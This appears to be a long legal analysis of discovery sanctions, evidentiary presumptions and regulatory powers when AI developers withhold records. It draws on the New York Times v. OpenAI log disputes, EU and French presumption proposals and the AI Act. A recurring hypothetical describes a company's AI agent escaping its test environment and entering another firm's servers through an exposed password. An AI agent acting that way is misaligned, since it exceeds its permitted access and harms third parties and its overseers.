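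*Insurance Corp. of Ireland v. Compagnie des Bauxites de Guinée* (1982) gives the modern test. Foreign insurers argued that a federal court in Pennsylvania had no jurisdiction over them, then repeatedly failed to produce records of their business there. After warning them, the judge imposed a sanction by ruling that the court had jurisdiction. The Supreme Court upheld the sanction because it was just and related specifically to the issue on which the insurers had withheld evidence.

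The test limits what Pellworth can ask for. The judge could make findings about what the agent did and what the staff knew, because the transcripts and staff messages would show both. But those records would not show how much the theft cost Pellworth, so she should not set the loss at $40 million on the basis of Corvane's refusal.

### Fee awards and inherent powers

Federal judges can also punish bad faith in litigation without relying on a specific rule. The Supreme Court confirmed this inherent power in *Chambers v. NASCO* (1991), where a man who had agreed to sell a television station used deception and delay to avoid completing the sale. The judge made him pay all of the buyer's legal costs, nearly $1 million.

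In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), the Court limited such awards. The Haeger family's motorhome had swerved off the road and overturned, and they blamed a Goodyear tyre. They asked for Goodyear's test data and eventually settled. Months later their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had withheld tests showing the tyre became unusually hot at motorway speeds.

The trial judge ordered Goodyear to pay $2.7 million, everything the family had spent on the case since the company's first dishonest answer. The Supreme Court sent the case back. It held that a judge using inherent powers to compensate a party can award only the legal fees that party would not have paid without the misconduct. Anything beyond that is punishment and requires the protections of a criminal case, as in the miners' union dispute. A judge can still award all the fees if the misconduct caused them all, as the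 Court thought it had in *Chambers*.

This rule makes fee awards a poor deterrent. Suppose Corvane's refusal costs Pellworth $600,000 in motions and expert work. Corvane would owe that amount only if the judge found out about the misconduct, so it would be risking $600,000 for a chance to avoid paying $40 million.

### The news publishers' case against OpenAI

The most detailed attempt to use these sanctions against an AI developer is still undecided. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft on 27 December 2023, and other news publishers later brought similar cases. The publishers say OpenAI copied millions of articles to train its models. They also object to ChatGPT reproducing passages from their articles in its answers, which they call regurgitation, and to it looking up articles online and drawing on them to answer users, which they call grounding. ChatGPT's output logs would show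 how often it does either.

In January 2025 the publishers complained that OpenAI was deleting those logs. Judge Wang at first refused to make the company keep everything, according to Law360's *OpenAI*, and asked whether it could separate or anonymise the relevant data. OpenAI replied that it had no existing way to keep only the conversations that mentioned the publishers' work.

On 13 May she issued her preservation order, which covered even logs that privacy laws would have required OpenAI to delete, according to Katten's *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026). Judge Sidney Stein, who presides over the litigation, upheld the order in June. He said it was a "permissible inference" that some users would delete their chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025).

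Meanwhile, the two sides were negotiating over how many logs OpenAI should produce. OpenAI complained in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times had at first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for a sample of 120 million and accepted OpenAI's offer of 20 million as a first step. In October 2025 OpenAI instead proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only conversations that involved the publishers' work.

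In November, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million conversations. OpenAI (2025) objected on grounds of proportionality and privacy, and Stein rejected the objection on 5 January 2026. Lee explains that even conversations containing none of the publishers' text were relevant, because they could show whether ChatGPT's answers compete with journalism.

Wang also wrote that OpenAI had either meant to produce the sample and then changed its mind, or had never meant to produce it and had removed users' identifying details as a tactic or for some unknown reason. She added that "neither bode well for OpenAI".

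### Nineteen billion redactions and an unprepared witness

OpenAI had delivered a version of the sample on 15 December 2025, with more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing on 15 January, Wang estimated that this came to over a thousand per conversation. OpenAI said it had used an AI redaction tool with some additions of its own, and called the redactions "intentionally robust". Wang said the additions had made the data "unusable". OpenAI supplied a less redacted version on 22 January, about a week before the main period for gathering evidence ended. The publishers say it still hid many of their own names and web addresses.

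Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had given the court five sworn statements, testified for the company on 27 and 28 January. Wang found that he had not been able to answer properly and that objections by OpenAI's lawyers had "impeded, delayed and frustrated" the questioning. She ordered him to testify again, without deciding whether he had prepared too little, prepared badly or misunderstood what a company's witness has to know.

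On 9 March the judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs. These dated from before it installed a filter to stop ChatGPT from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). She put off deciding a request for sanctions.

Monaco's second round of testimony, on 8 April, led the publishers to make a larger request. In their *Memorandum of Law in Support of News Plaintiffs' Motion for Sanctions*, filed on 9 July, they claimed that OpenAI had hidden its ability to search its data. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" and said the publishers were trying to invade the privacy of people with no connection to the case, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI faces sanctions bid* (2026).

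OpenAI filed its opposition in mid-August. MLex's *OpenAI says news outlets' sanctions motion seeks to 'rewrite history'* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the publishers want an "end run around proving their case". According to Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs' Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026), OpenAI also said the publishers were treating routine practices in a hard-fought lawsuit as misconduct.

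### The five sanctions

The publishers seek five sanctions. The table lists each one with the publishers' legal basis for it and OpenAI's most direct response, taken from its opposition or other filings.

| Sanction sought | Publishers' legal basis | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million conversations | Rule 37(b), for disobeying orders; Rule 37(e)(1), for losing logs; inherent powers | It did not breach the preservation order |
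| Find that the logs contain, or would have shown, "substantial and systematic" grounding and regurgitation | Rule 37(b), (c), (d) and (e)(1); inherent powers | The publishers are trying to avoid proving their case, and verbatim copying is very rare |
| Bar OpenAI from arguing otherwise | The same rules | It did not misrepresent its ability to search |
| Tell the jury about these findings and that they are binding | The rules behind the findings, or Rule 37(e)(2) if OpenAI intended to deprive the publishers of the logs | The publishers have mischaracterised what happened |
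| Make OpenAI pay lawyers' and experts' fees | Rule 37(b) and (d); inherent powers | Its conduct was routine, and it spent "hundreds of hours and millions of dollars" on discovery |

Rule 37(c) covers a party that fails to disclose required information or to correct an earlier answer. Rule 37(d) covers a party that ignores written questions or does not turn up to testify, and New York courts treat sending an unprepared company witness as not turning up. The publishers also want Wang or Stein to tell jurors, under Rule 37(e)(2), that OpenAI deleted billions of logs.

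The publishers also want to keep using the 20 million conversations themselves, to show how ChatGPT works but not how often it copies. This follows from their argument, though it seems one-sided. If OpenAI distorted the sample, it should not benefit from the distortion, but individual conversations could still show what the product does.

### What the judge has to decide

No ruling on the motion appears to have become public by late November 2026. Wang has criticized the redactions and the testimony on the record, but she has not publicly found that OpenAI lied about its search tools or broke the preservation order. In February she referred to an "ongoing issue about how and whether" OpenAI had complied with that order.

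The accusation about search tools looks serious. In May 2025 Monaco swore that OpenAI had no mechanism to search a large set of output logs for specific content and would have to design one. According to the publishers, he testified in April 2026 that OpenAI already had more than 80 million conversations with identifying details removed and tools to search them. It had built these for Project Giraffe, an internal effort to study regurgitation. The largest set, 78 million conversations, had existed since June 2023.

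OpenAI has argued that the publishers were asking about something different from what Giraffe does. Both accounts could be partly right, because a tool that searches 78 million prepared conversations may not be able to search tens of billions in storage. But 78 million is nearly four times the sample that OpenAI told the court would be slow and expensive to prepare. Even if Monaco's statement was literally true, it left out something the judge would have wanted to know. Much of his later testimony is blacked out in the public version of the motion, so outsiders cannot check the publishers' summary of it.

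In May 2026 OpenAI added that the set of 78 million had been available to the publishers since April 2025, on the computer where they inspected training data. If that is true, the publishers could have found the set themselves, and OpenAI spent months arguing against handing over something it had already made available.

The publishers' argument is weaker where it combines logs that OpenAI deleted with logs that it compressed. They say compression made tens of billions of conversations unsearchable, but OpenAI planned to extract and decompress conversations from storage to create the sample of 20 million conversations, so compression does not destroy them. The deletions they allege cover nearly all the logs from OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, and billions of conversations that users had deleted or chosen not to save.

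The publishers also say OpenAI deleted or replaced 10% of the conversations chosen for the sample. They attribute about a million replacements (5%) to continued deletion and 731,402 (under 4%) to a processing error, but these add up to about 9%. The dates matter more than the percentage because they determine which duty OpenAI would have broken. The publishers say the deletions occurred while the preservation order was in force, but the general duty under that order ended on 26 September 2025. After that date, losing conversations already chosen as evidence would have broken a different duty.

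The choice of rule could decide the motion. The harshest sanctions under Rule 37(e) require intent, but the publishers cite a New York ruling that negligence is enough under Rule 37(b). OpenAI can respond that Rule 37(e) specifically governs lost electronic records and that the publishers should not be able to avoid its intent requirement by citing a preservation order. The committee that wrote Rule 37(e) also said the rule stops judges from using their inherent powers to get around its limits.

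Under the committee's notes, a judge in a case without intent may exclude a particular piece of evidence to make up for the loss of other evidence that might have contradicted it, but she should not use the milder measures to take away a party's central claim or defence. Barring OpenAI from citing the sample would probably be permitted. A finding that ChatGPT systematically copies news articles would be much harder to justify on the basis of careless deletion alone.

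The publishers have a better argument for that finding if the judge accepts that OpenAI concealed evidence it still had, because Rules 37(b), (c) and (d) would then apply. But they have since received the additional logs. If those logs show widespread copying, their experts can say so, and the judge does not have to assume it. The publishers reply that the evidence came too late, quoting the Second Circuit's warning in the cinema case that "hopelessly belated compliance should not be accorded great weight".

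That reply is strongest on grounding, in which ChatGPT looks up articles online. The publishers say that the extra 88 million logs contain no grounded conversations, and that too few remain in the 20 million sample after the replacements. A judge could therefore make a narrower finding about grounding and leave the amount of regurgitation to the experts.

The fee request has a similar weakness under *Goodyear*. OpenAI should clearly pay for Monaco's second deposition if OpenAI's conduct caused the first to fail. But the publishers also want the cost of negotiating the 20 million sample, which they say they might not have needed had they known about the Giraffe data. Since that data contained no lookups, they would have needed another sample anyway. A judge would have to separate the costs caused by OpenAI's alleged concealment from those the publishers would have incurred regardless.

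Stein has already excluded evidence in this litigation, though it was the plaintiffs' evidence, not OpenAI's. On 6 October 2026 he struck out an extra report by an expert for the authors suing OpenAI and barred the plaintiffs from relying on a study of market harm (PayAuthors, *Judge strikes the authors' supplemental expert report*, 2026). OpenAI says the plaintiffs' lawyers had not disclosed that they funded the study.

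### Why a finding could matter more than fees

The Times had spent more than $28 million on its legal fight with AI companies by July 2026, the Los Angeles Times reports. Even if OpenAI had to repay all of it, which *Goodyear* would almost certainly prevent, the sum would be small for a company that the publishers value at $1 trillion in their motion.

The evidence about outputs matters far more. In October OpenAI told the court that its expert had found 24 cases of verbatim copying in the 20 million conversations, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). That is 1.2 per million. OpenAI added that the publishers' experts had found similarly low rates. If the judge granted the first three sanctions, OpenAI could not use the figure at trial, and jurors would have to accept that copying was substantial and systematic.

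The missing conversations could explain the low figure only if they were very different from the rest. To raise the total from 24 to 240, the million conversations that OpenAI allegedly deleted from the sample would have had to contain about 217 cases, roughly 180 times the rate in the rest. Random deletion would not produce such a difference, but deletion by users might if people who use ChatGPT to get around paywalls are especially likely to erase their chats, as Stein's comment in June 2025 suggested. Nobody has shown that the difference is anywhere near that large.

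The expert's figure also counts only verbatim copying, so ChatGPT could look up an article and paraphrase it for thousands of users without adding to the total. Because the publishers fear losing readers to such summaries, a finding about grounding might be more valuable to them than one about regurgitation.

Either finding would help them on fair use, the rule that lets people copy protected work without permission for certain purposes. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the defendant used and the effect on its market. OpenAI relies on two California rulings from June 2025, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, in which judges accepted that training AI models on books could be fair use. In *Bartz*, the authors did not claim that the model had given users infringing copies, and the judge said they would have had a different case if it had.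 In *Kadrey*, the experts could not get Meta's model to reproduce more than 50 words of any book. OpenAI would have more trouble relying on either ruling if the court had already found systematic copying in ChatGPT's answers.

But the finding would not settle whether training is fair use, because a model could learn from articles lawfully and still reproduce some of them unlawfully. The publishers' own request for summary judgment, a decision without a trial, covers only training. They would still have to show that OpenAI had no good fair use defence for the copies it made before ChatGPT answered anyone. According to PayAuthors' *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment* (2026), the publishers also argue that looking up their articles to answer questions is not fair use, but a finding that ChatGPT often does this would not show that it is illegal.

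The finding also would not identify which articles ChatGPT copied, and copyright damages depend on the number of works infringed. The publishers claim that OpenAI infringed 10.8 million works (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*). At the usual statutory minimum of $750 per work, damages would be $8.1 billion. OpenAI disputes whether the publishers own millions of the articles and registered them, and whether each article should count separately, which only evidence about particular articles could resolve.

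Another difficulty is that Microsoft is also a defendant, but the motion accuses only OpenAI of misconduct. The reasoning in *Hammond* gives no basis for presuming that Microsoft's defence is weak because OpenAI withheld evidence. If both companies faced the same jury, the judge would probably have to tell jurors to treat the copying as proven against OpenAI while deciding for themselves whether the publishers had proved it against Microsoft.

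Timing could also make the finding less useful. In September the parties asked Stein to decide fair use without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that on 6 November he accepted 56 briefs on the question from outside groups. If he decides fair use before anyone rules on the sanctions, he will have to do so while the parties still dispute the sample's reliability. If he rules for OpenAI on every claim, there will be no jury to instruct, and the publishers may have little left to gain from the motion except fees.

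## Presumptions and substitute evidence when the record is not produced

The news publishers have spent months trying to convince a judge that OpenAI's conduct was bad enough to justify a sanction. A legislature can spare claimants that argument by writing a rebuttable presumption into a statute. Under such a presumption, if a company does not produce a required record, the court must accept a fact specified in the statute as true until the company disproves it.

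An American federal judge can order an adverse inference for lost electronic records only after finding intent. A statutory presumption applies automatically when a company fails to disclose records, without proof of intent.

### The burden of producing evidence and the burden of persuasion

Some presumptions require a company only to produce enough evidence that a reasonable judge or jury could believe it. Others give the company the burden of persuasion, so it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

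Under Rule 301 of the U.S. Federal Rules of Evidence, a presumption in a civil case shifts only the burden of production unless a statute provides otherwise. Suppose a statute presumes that Corvane trained a model on a certain novel. Corvane's engineer testifies that she searched the dataset and did not find the book. The novelist's lawyer cannot search the dataset, and the jury finds the evidence evenly balanced. Under Rule 301 the novelist loses, because the engineer's testimony met Corvane's burden of production and the novelist still had the burden of persuasion. If the statute had shifted the burden of persuasion, Corvane would lose.

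An American-style presumption therefore works well against a company that offers no evidence, but much less well against one with a plausible witness. European presumptions are often stronger. In German civil law, for example, a company generally has to disprove whatever a statute presumes.

### One law and three proposals

The EU has enacted one such presumption in the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), which covers injuries from defective products, including software. The other three measures are proposals about copyright. In the United States, the TRAIN Act would let copyright owners demand training records. The Senate bill, *Transparency and Responsibility for Artificial Intelligence Networks Act*, and a House bill contain the same presumption. In France, the Assemblée nationale's *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation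 des contenus culturels* (2026) would create a presumption that an AI provider had used a protected work. In a resolution, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026), the European Parliament asks the European Commission to propose something similar for the whole EU.

| Measure | What triggers the presumption | What the court presumes | How the company rebuts it | What remains open |
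|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | The defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence as required | The product was defective | It shows that the product was not defective | The damage and, unless a further presumption applies, its cause |
| TRAIN Act (US bills) | The developer fails to comply with a subpoena | The developer copied the work | It produces evidence that it did not | Ownership, fair use and damages |
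| French bill | A clue makes use of the work plausible | The provider used the work | It proves that it did not | Whether the use was illegal, and damages |
| European Parliament resolution | The provider has not fully met the resolution's transparency duties | The provider used protected works | The resolution does not say | The resolution leaves the details to a future proposal |

The French bill differs from the others because a company could face the presumption without having refused to disclose anything. The bill still encourages record-keeping, since a developer with a searchable list of its training data could rebut the presumption more easily.

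### An injury claim under the Product Liability Directive

The directive applies to products first supplied in the EU after 8 December 2026. The original cutoff was 9 December, but the old directive covers only products marketed before 9 December, so neither directive would have covered a product launched that day. The EU corrected the mistake in May 2026.

Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person could not rely on the directive directly against a private company. The courts would have to interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the injured person might be able to sue the state for its delay.

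The directive would not help Pellworth because it compensates only individuals, for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of data that they do not use professionally. Suppose instead that Germany has put the directive into law, and that in January 2027 Corvane starts selling an AI agent there to control household water heaters. In March a customer, Anna Keller, steps into a shower at 68°C and is badly burned. She says the agent raised the temperature, but Corvane says she had asked for hotter water. Only the agent's log, which Corvane alone has, would settle the dispute.

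Keller sues and presents her hospital records and a neighbour's photograph of the heater's display. At this stage, her evidence only has to make her claim plausible, not prove it. The court can then require Corvane to disclose the log as far as necessary and proportionate, while taking measures to protect trade secrets. It can also require Corvane to present the log in a form that Keller's side can easily understand.

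If Corvane does not disclose the log, the court presumes that the agent was defective. Keller does not have to show that Corvane was hiding anything.

She still has to link the defect to her burns. The court presumes this link too if it has "established" that the product is defective and that the harm is typical of such a defect. Scalding is typical of a fault in a water heater's controls. If Corvane argued that a presumed defect is not an "established" one, a court would probably reject the argument, because that reading would make the first presumption much less useful.

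Corvane can rebut both presumptions. It might show that a broken valve let hot water past a control that was working properly. But it would probably need the log to prove that Keller had asked for hotter water. The presumption therefore encourages disclosure, because a company with a helpful record has to produce it to avoid losing.

Keller would still have to prove her injuries and losses. Corvane could escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, although the directive lets member states withhold this defence in some circumstances.

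The directive is weaker if Corvane's timer erased the log before Keller complained. Article 9 covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", so Corvane could argue that it had not failed to disclose anything. Keller would then need another presumption. A court must presume a defect if she shows that one is likely and that technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. It must also presume one if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm she suffered. The directive's preamble gives the example of a product without legally required logging, but the AI Act's logging rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

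The Commission's AI Liability Directive, proposed in September 2022 and since withdrawn, dealt with lost records more directly. EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495* describes it as a companion measure that set common rules on disclosure and the burden of proof for fault-based claims over harm caused by an AI system. If a defendant disobeyed an order to disclose or preserve evidence about a high-risk system, the court would have presumed the breach of the duty of care that the evidence was meant to prove.

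The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Companies as well as individuals could have used the proposal, but Pellworth would probably not have benefited, because Corvane's agent was probably not a high-risk system.

### A copyright claim in the United States

Suppose Claire Aubert, a French novelist, finds that Corvane's chatbot can recite two paragraphs from the middle of a little-known novel she published in 2016. Under the TRAIN Act, she could seek Corvane's training records without first suing the company, by asking the clerk of any federal district court for a subpoena. She would have to swear that she honestly believed Corvane had trained on her work and that she would use the records only to protect her rights. The clerk would check the paperwork and issue the subpoena without a judge deciding whether her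 belief was reasonable.

Corvane would then have to give Aubert copies of her works from its training material, or records identifying them with certainty. She could not demand records about anyone else's books. A court could penalise her if she had requested the subpoena in bad faith.

If Corvane failed to comply, Aubert would gain a presumption that it "made copies" of her novel. The bill's wording covers only copying, although a summary by ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, describes this as a presumption of infringement. Corvane could still argue that the copying was fair use, and if it won that argument, the presumption would not have helped Aubert.

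The presumption also might not persuade Corvane to disclose. If its records show that it knowingly downloaded Aubert's novel from a pirate library, and she registered the book in time, they could help her prove wilful infringement and claim much higher statutory damages. Corvane might prefer the court to presume that it made a copy, since this would reveal nothing about how it got the book or what its staff knew. The bill also keeps the ordinary penalties for disobeying a subpoena, including contempt, and Aubert would probably need them.

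Neither bill has become law. Senators from both parties introduced their version in 2025, and the House version followed on 22 January 2026, according to Mondaq's *New House Bill On AI Transparency Aims To Pull Back The Curtain*. In August, Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed both as introduced. If neither passes before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, both will lapse and their sponsors would have to reintroduce them.

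*How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (Giella, 2026) reports that the White House has advised Congress to leave fair use to the courts. The TRAIN Act would leave it to them, which may help the bill's chances. But the administration also believes that training on copyrighted works is lawful, and in September the Justice Department filed a brief supporting OpenAI. If the courts agree, authors will have less use for proof that a developer copied their books to train a model.

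### The same claim in France

The chatbot reproduced two paragraphs from Aubert's novel. Under the French bill, that would probably be enough of a clue to make it plausible that Corvane had used the book. The court would then presume that it had unless Corvane proved otherwise, so Aubert would not need a subpoena.

The Conseil d'Etat, France's highest administrative court, also advises on proposed laws. Its *Avis sur une proposition de loi* (2026) explains that a single clue could be enough to raise the presumption. The clue might come from the system's answers, a technical analysis, a scientific article, a company's public statements or facts that emerged in a foreign lawsuit. American discovery could therefore help French authors. If the New York cases revealed which books OpenAI had used, a court in Paris could treat that information as a clue.

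The senators who wrote the bill first proposed presuming that a company had "exploited" a work. The Conseil d'Etat suggested "used" instead, because "exploited" overlapped with the right to control copying, which EU law defines. It also stressed that presuming use differs from presuming infringement. EU law allows companies to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections, unless the owner has reserved the right to refuse. AI developers rely on this exception for training.

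If Corvane did so, the judge would have to examine how it obtained Aubert's novel and whether she or her publisher had opted out. Corvane would need at least some of its training records to answer. The French presumption is therefore more useful to Aubert than the American one, because Corvane would have a reason to disclose how it got the book even after accepting that it had used it.

The French Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026. A committee of the National Assembly, the lower house, approved it unchanged by 29 votes to 8 on 2 June, according to CNews' *IA générative* (2026). The full Assembly ran out of time to debate it on 11 June and 19 November. The representative of Sacem, a French music rights organisation, accused President Emmanuel Macron's party of obstructing the debate with 110 amendments, according to Journal du Net's *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu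 être examinée à l'Assemblée*. The bill could return on 4 February 2027.

The European Parliament passed its resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions (Lacourt, 2026, *European Parliament resolution on copyright and generative AI*). The resolution is not binding, and the Commission would have to propose a law before anything changed.

A law that followed the resolution closely would be much harsher than the French bill. The resolution calls for a list of every protected work that a provider used, and for the presumption to apply wherever a provider has "not fully" met its transparency duties. Copyright exists without registration, so almost any text or photograph on the internet might belong on the list. Few developers could be sure their list was complete, and one omission might lead a court to presume that they had used works they had not used. The resolution would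 also make a provider pay the reasonable legal costs of any rights holder who won.

### Objections to the copyright presumptions

A presumption will sometimes be wrong. KultureGeek's *IA générative et droit d'auteur* reports that possible clues under the French bill include output "in the style of" an author. This would be poor evidence of training on the author's work if the model could have learned the style from reviews, imitators or quotations.

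Bayes' rule shows that some clues are much stronger evidence of training than others. Suppose there is an even chance that Corvane trained on Aubert's novel. If its chatbot would summarise the plot correctly 90% of the time after training on the book and 70% of the time from reviews alone, a correct summary raises the probability of training only from 50% to 56%. If it would recite two obscure paragraphs 10% of the time after training on the book and 0.1% of the time otherwise, a recital raises the probability from 50% to 99%. These figures are invented, but a French judge could make the same distinction when deciding whether a clue makes it plausible that Corvane used the book. The TRAIN Act doesn't require this check, because an author's sincere belief is enough to get a subpoena.

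Opponents also worry about smaller developers. Prisca Thévenot, a member of Macron's party, warned that the French bill could penalise the country's leading companies, CNews reports. *Les Français privés de certaines IA ?* (Boero, 2026) reports that industry groups said some models might leave France but gave no examples. The bill's supporters reply that the rule would also apply to OpenAI, Google and other foreign companies.

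The more convincing complaint is about start-ups that build products on other companies' models. The presumption covers providers of both models and complete AI systems, so Aubert could sue a start-up that had never seen the training data. The Conseil d'Etat points out that the start-up could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on some or all of the liability, but it would still have to hire lawyers first. A better solution would let the start-up avoid the presumption by promptly naming its supplier. The Product Liability Directive has a comparable rule for distributors, who can avoid liability by identifying a responsible company within a month.

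Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French AI developer Mistral, argues that proving a work was not among billions of words would expose his company's trade secrets, according to Journal du Net. He would prefer a revenue-based levy on all AI providers operating commercially in Europe, to support European culture.

A levy would raise money without proof of copying, but Aubert still would not learn whether Mistral had used her book. His secrecy objection is also weaker than it seems, because a court-appointed expert could search the dataset for distinctive passages from her novel and report only whether they appeared. Such searches are technically possible. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, released OLMoTrace, which matches its models' answers against trillions of words of training text within seconds.

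A developer that no longer has the dataset would be in a harder position. Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that the French bill requires developers to prove a negative, which is impossible. That may be true for a developer that lawfully discarded its data years ago. The bill would also apply to lawsuits already under way, so some developers could lose because they didn't keep records that no law had required.

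The French parliament could solve this by limiting the presumption to models trained after the law took effect. Developers would then know they needed to keep a searchable index, and it would be fair to hold them responsible if they did not.

### Secondary evidence and court-appointed experts

A claimant without a presumption can sometimes use other evidence to prove what a missing record contained. American courts normally require the original of a document to prove its contents. Rule 1004 of the Federal Rules of Evidence allows other evidence if the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the party offering that evidence got rid of them in bad faith. It also allows other evidence if an opponent had the original and knew that its contents would be at issue, but does not produce it at trial.

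The rule does not rank the substitutes. If Corvane's transcripts are gone, Pellworth could offer an engineer's message quoting several lines of one, a summary written for management, or testimony from the person who read the alert on 4 March. The jury would decide how far to believe them. Pellworth could offer this evidence without proving that Corvane deleted anything on purpose.

The exception for bad faith can stop a company that destroyed its records from offering a more flattering version in their place. In *Seiler v. Lucasfilm* (1986), the artist Lee Seiler claimed that the makers of *The Empire Strikes Back* had copied his drawings of giant walking machines. He had no originals from before the film's release, only reconstructions. After a seven-day hearing, the trial judge found that he had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith and excluded the reconstructions. The Ninth Circuit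 upheld the decision. If Corvane wiped its transcripts to defeat Pellworth's claim, its engineer could not then testify to the jury that they were harmless.

Judges can also appoint their own expert. Under Rule 706, both sides may question the expert, and the judge decides how they share the cost. In Pellworth's case, an expert might search Corvane's backups, recover deleted files or use its cloud bills to estimate how long the agent ran. The expert could also check whether a timer erased the transcripts or someone deleted them by hand, but could not recover the agent's reasoning if every copy was gone.

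### Sampling

Sampling works when the records exist but there are too many to examine. In the ChatGPT case, OpenAI's expert found 24 instances of verbatim copying in the sample of 20 million conversations. If the sample was random and the expert found every instance, the true rate is probably between about 0.8 and 1.8 per million conversations. Even this low rate would mean between about 15,000 and 36,000 instances across 20 billion stored conversations. The estimate is unreliable, though, if OpenAI deleted some of the conversations, as the publishers allege.

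The court should order Corvane to produce all 60 transcripts, because sampling is a bad way to investigate a particular incident, where one record may matter more than all the others. If a single transcript showed that a staff member had told the agent to enter Pellworth's servers, a random selection of ten would miss it five times out of six.

### Testing a model for traces of its training data

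Even if a developer withholds its dataset, an expert can test the model. The simplest method is to enter the beginning of a passage and see whether the model continues it word for word. Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. But even the largest models they tested had not memorised most books.

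A long, exact match between a model's output and an obscure text is strong evidence that the text was in the training data. Failure to find a match is very weak evidence that it wasn't. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the experts could extract only short fragments of the plaintiffs' books, although Meta had trained on them.

Membership inference is a more general test. An expert measures the probability the model assigns to each word of a text, on the theory that these probabilities will be higher for text it was trained on. Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, tried several versions of the test on models whose training data was public. In most settings, they did barely better than guessing. One reason is that developers often train on a text only once or a few times, so it leaves little trace. Another is that texts in the training data often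 overlap with texts outside it.

Courts would also need to know how often such a test wrongly indicates that a developer trained on a book. To measure this properly, an expert would have to retrain the model without the disputed book and run the test on it, which would be far too expensive for a large model. An author planning ahead could hide a random string of characters in online copies of her work and later test whether the model gives it an unusually high probability, but that would not help with a novel published in 2016.

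Even the best result would show only that the model had learned from the text. It would not show whether the developer had bought the book or downloaded it from a pirate site, who approved the decision, or whether the passage came from the book itself or a review that quoted it. Those facts could determine whether the use was lawful and how much the developer owed, and only the training records and staff messages contain them.

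### Testing a model after an incident

Pellworth might ask an expert to rerun Corvane's agent in a copy of the test environment. If the agent escaped in 40 of 1,000 attempts, that would be good evidence that Corvane could have discovered the danger by testing properly. This would support a claim of carelessness.

Running the agent again would not show what happened in March. An agent can act differently each time it runs, and its behaviour depends on what it finds. The exposed password that let it into Pellworth's servers may be gone. Above all, new runs would not show what Corvane's staff knew on 4 March or why they let the test continue.

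Under Article 92 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose AI model and evaluate it if the information obtained through Article 91 requests is not enough to assess whether the provider has complied. It can also do this to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole, particularly after a warning from its scientific panel of independent experts. It must first consult the AI Board, which represents the member states.

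The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out an Article 92 evaluation. It can demand access through an API or other technical means, including source code, and fine a provider that refuses. An evaluation with this access is a much better substitute for the missing record than a test by an outsider who can only type questions into a chatbot. With the source code, experts might find out how a developer filtered its data or whether it built a way for staff to stop an agent.

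However, Article 92 is meant for evaluating models, not for reconstructing incidents, and it gives the Commission no power to award Pellworth compensation. The evaluation could also miss the fault if Corvane had changed the model since March. The experts would need the version that was running at the time, and Article 92 does not require a provider to keep it.

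## Fines for not answering a regulator or not reporting an incident

The European Commission would normally ask a provider for information before evaluating its model. It can fine a provider that ignores the request or answers falsely, even if nobody has sued. The Commission itself decides whether the provider broke its duty and sets the fine, and a provider that disagrees has to go to court. Some laws also penalise a developer for failing to report an incident that no regulator has asked about.

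### What the Commission can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a provider for the documentation that Articles 53 and 55 require it to draw up, and for any other information needed to assess whether the provider has complied with the Act.

The power to ask for additional information matters more after an incident, because the required documentation does not include agent transcripts or staff messages. Suppose Corvane sold its model in Europe. The Commission could demand the 60 transcripts if it needed them to judge whether Corvane had properly assessed the risk of an escape, but not just to help Pellworth win damages.

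According to the official text published by the European Commission, the AI Office may choose to hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before sending a request. The Act's scientific panel can also ask the Commission to send one, if it gives reasons and needs the information for its work. Article 91 sets no standard deadline, so the Commission chooses one for each request.

### Silence, false answers and the 3% cap

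The European Commission's *Article 101* lets the Commission fine a provider that fails to comply with a request or supplies "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The maximum fine is 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. The €15 million maximum therefore applies only to companies with a turnover below €500 million. Corvane, with a turnover of $2 billion, could be fined up to $60 million.

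Article 91 requires the Commission to warn providers about fines for bad answers but does not mention a warning about fines for failing to reply. The lack of a warning would be a weak defence for a company that never replied, because Article 91 also requires the provider to supply the information and Article 101 expressly covers a failure to comply.

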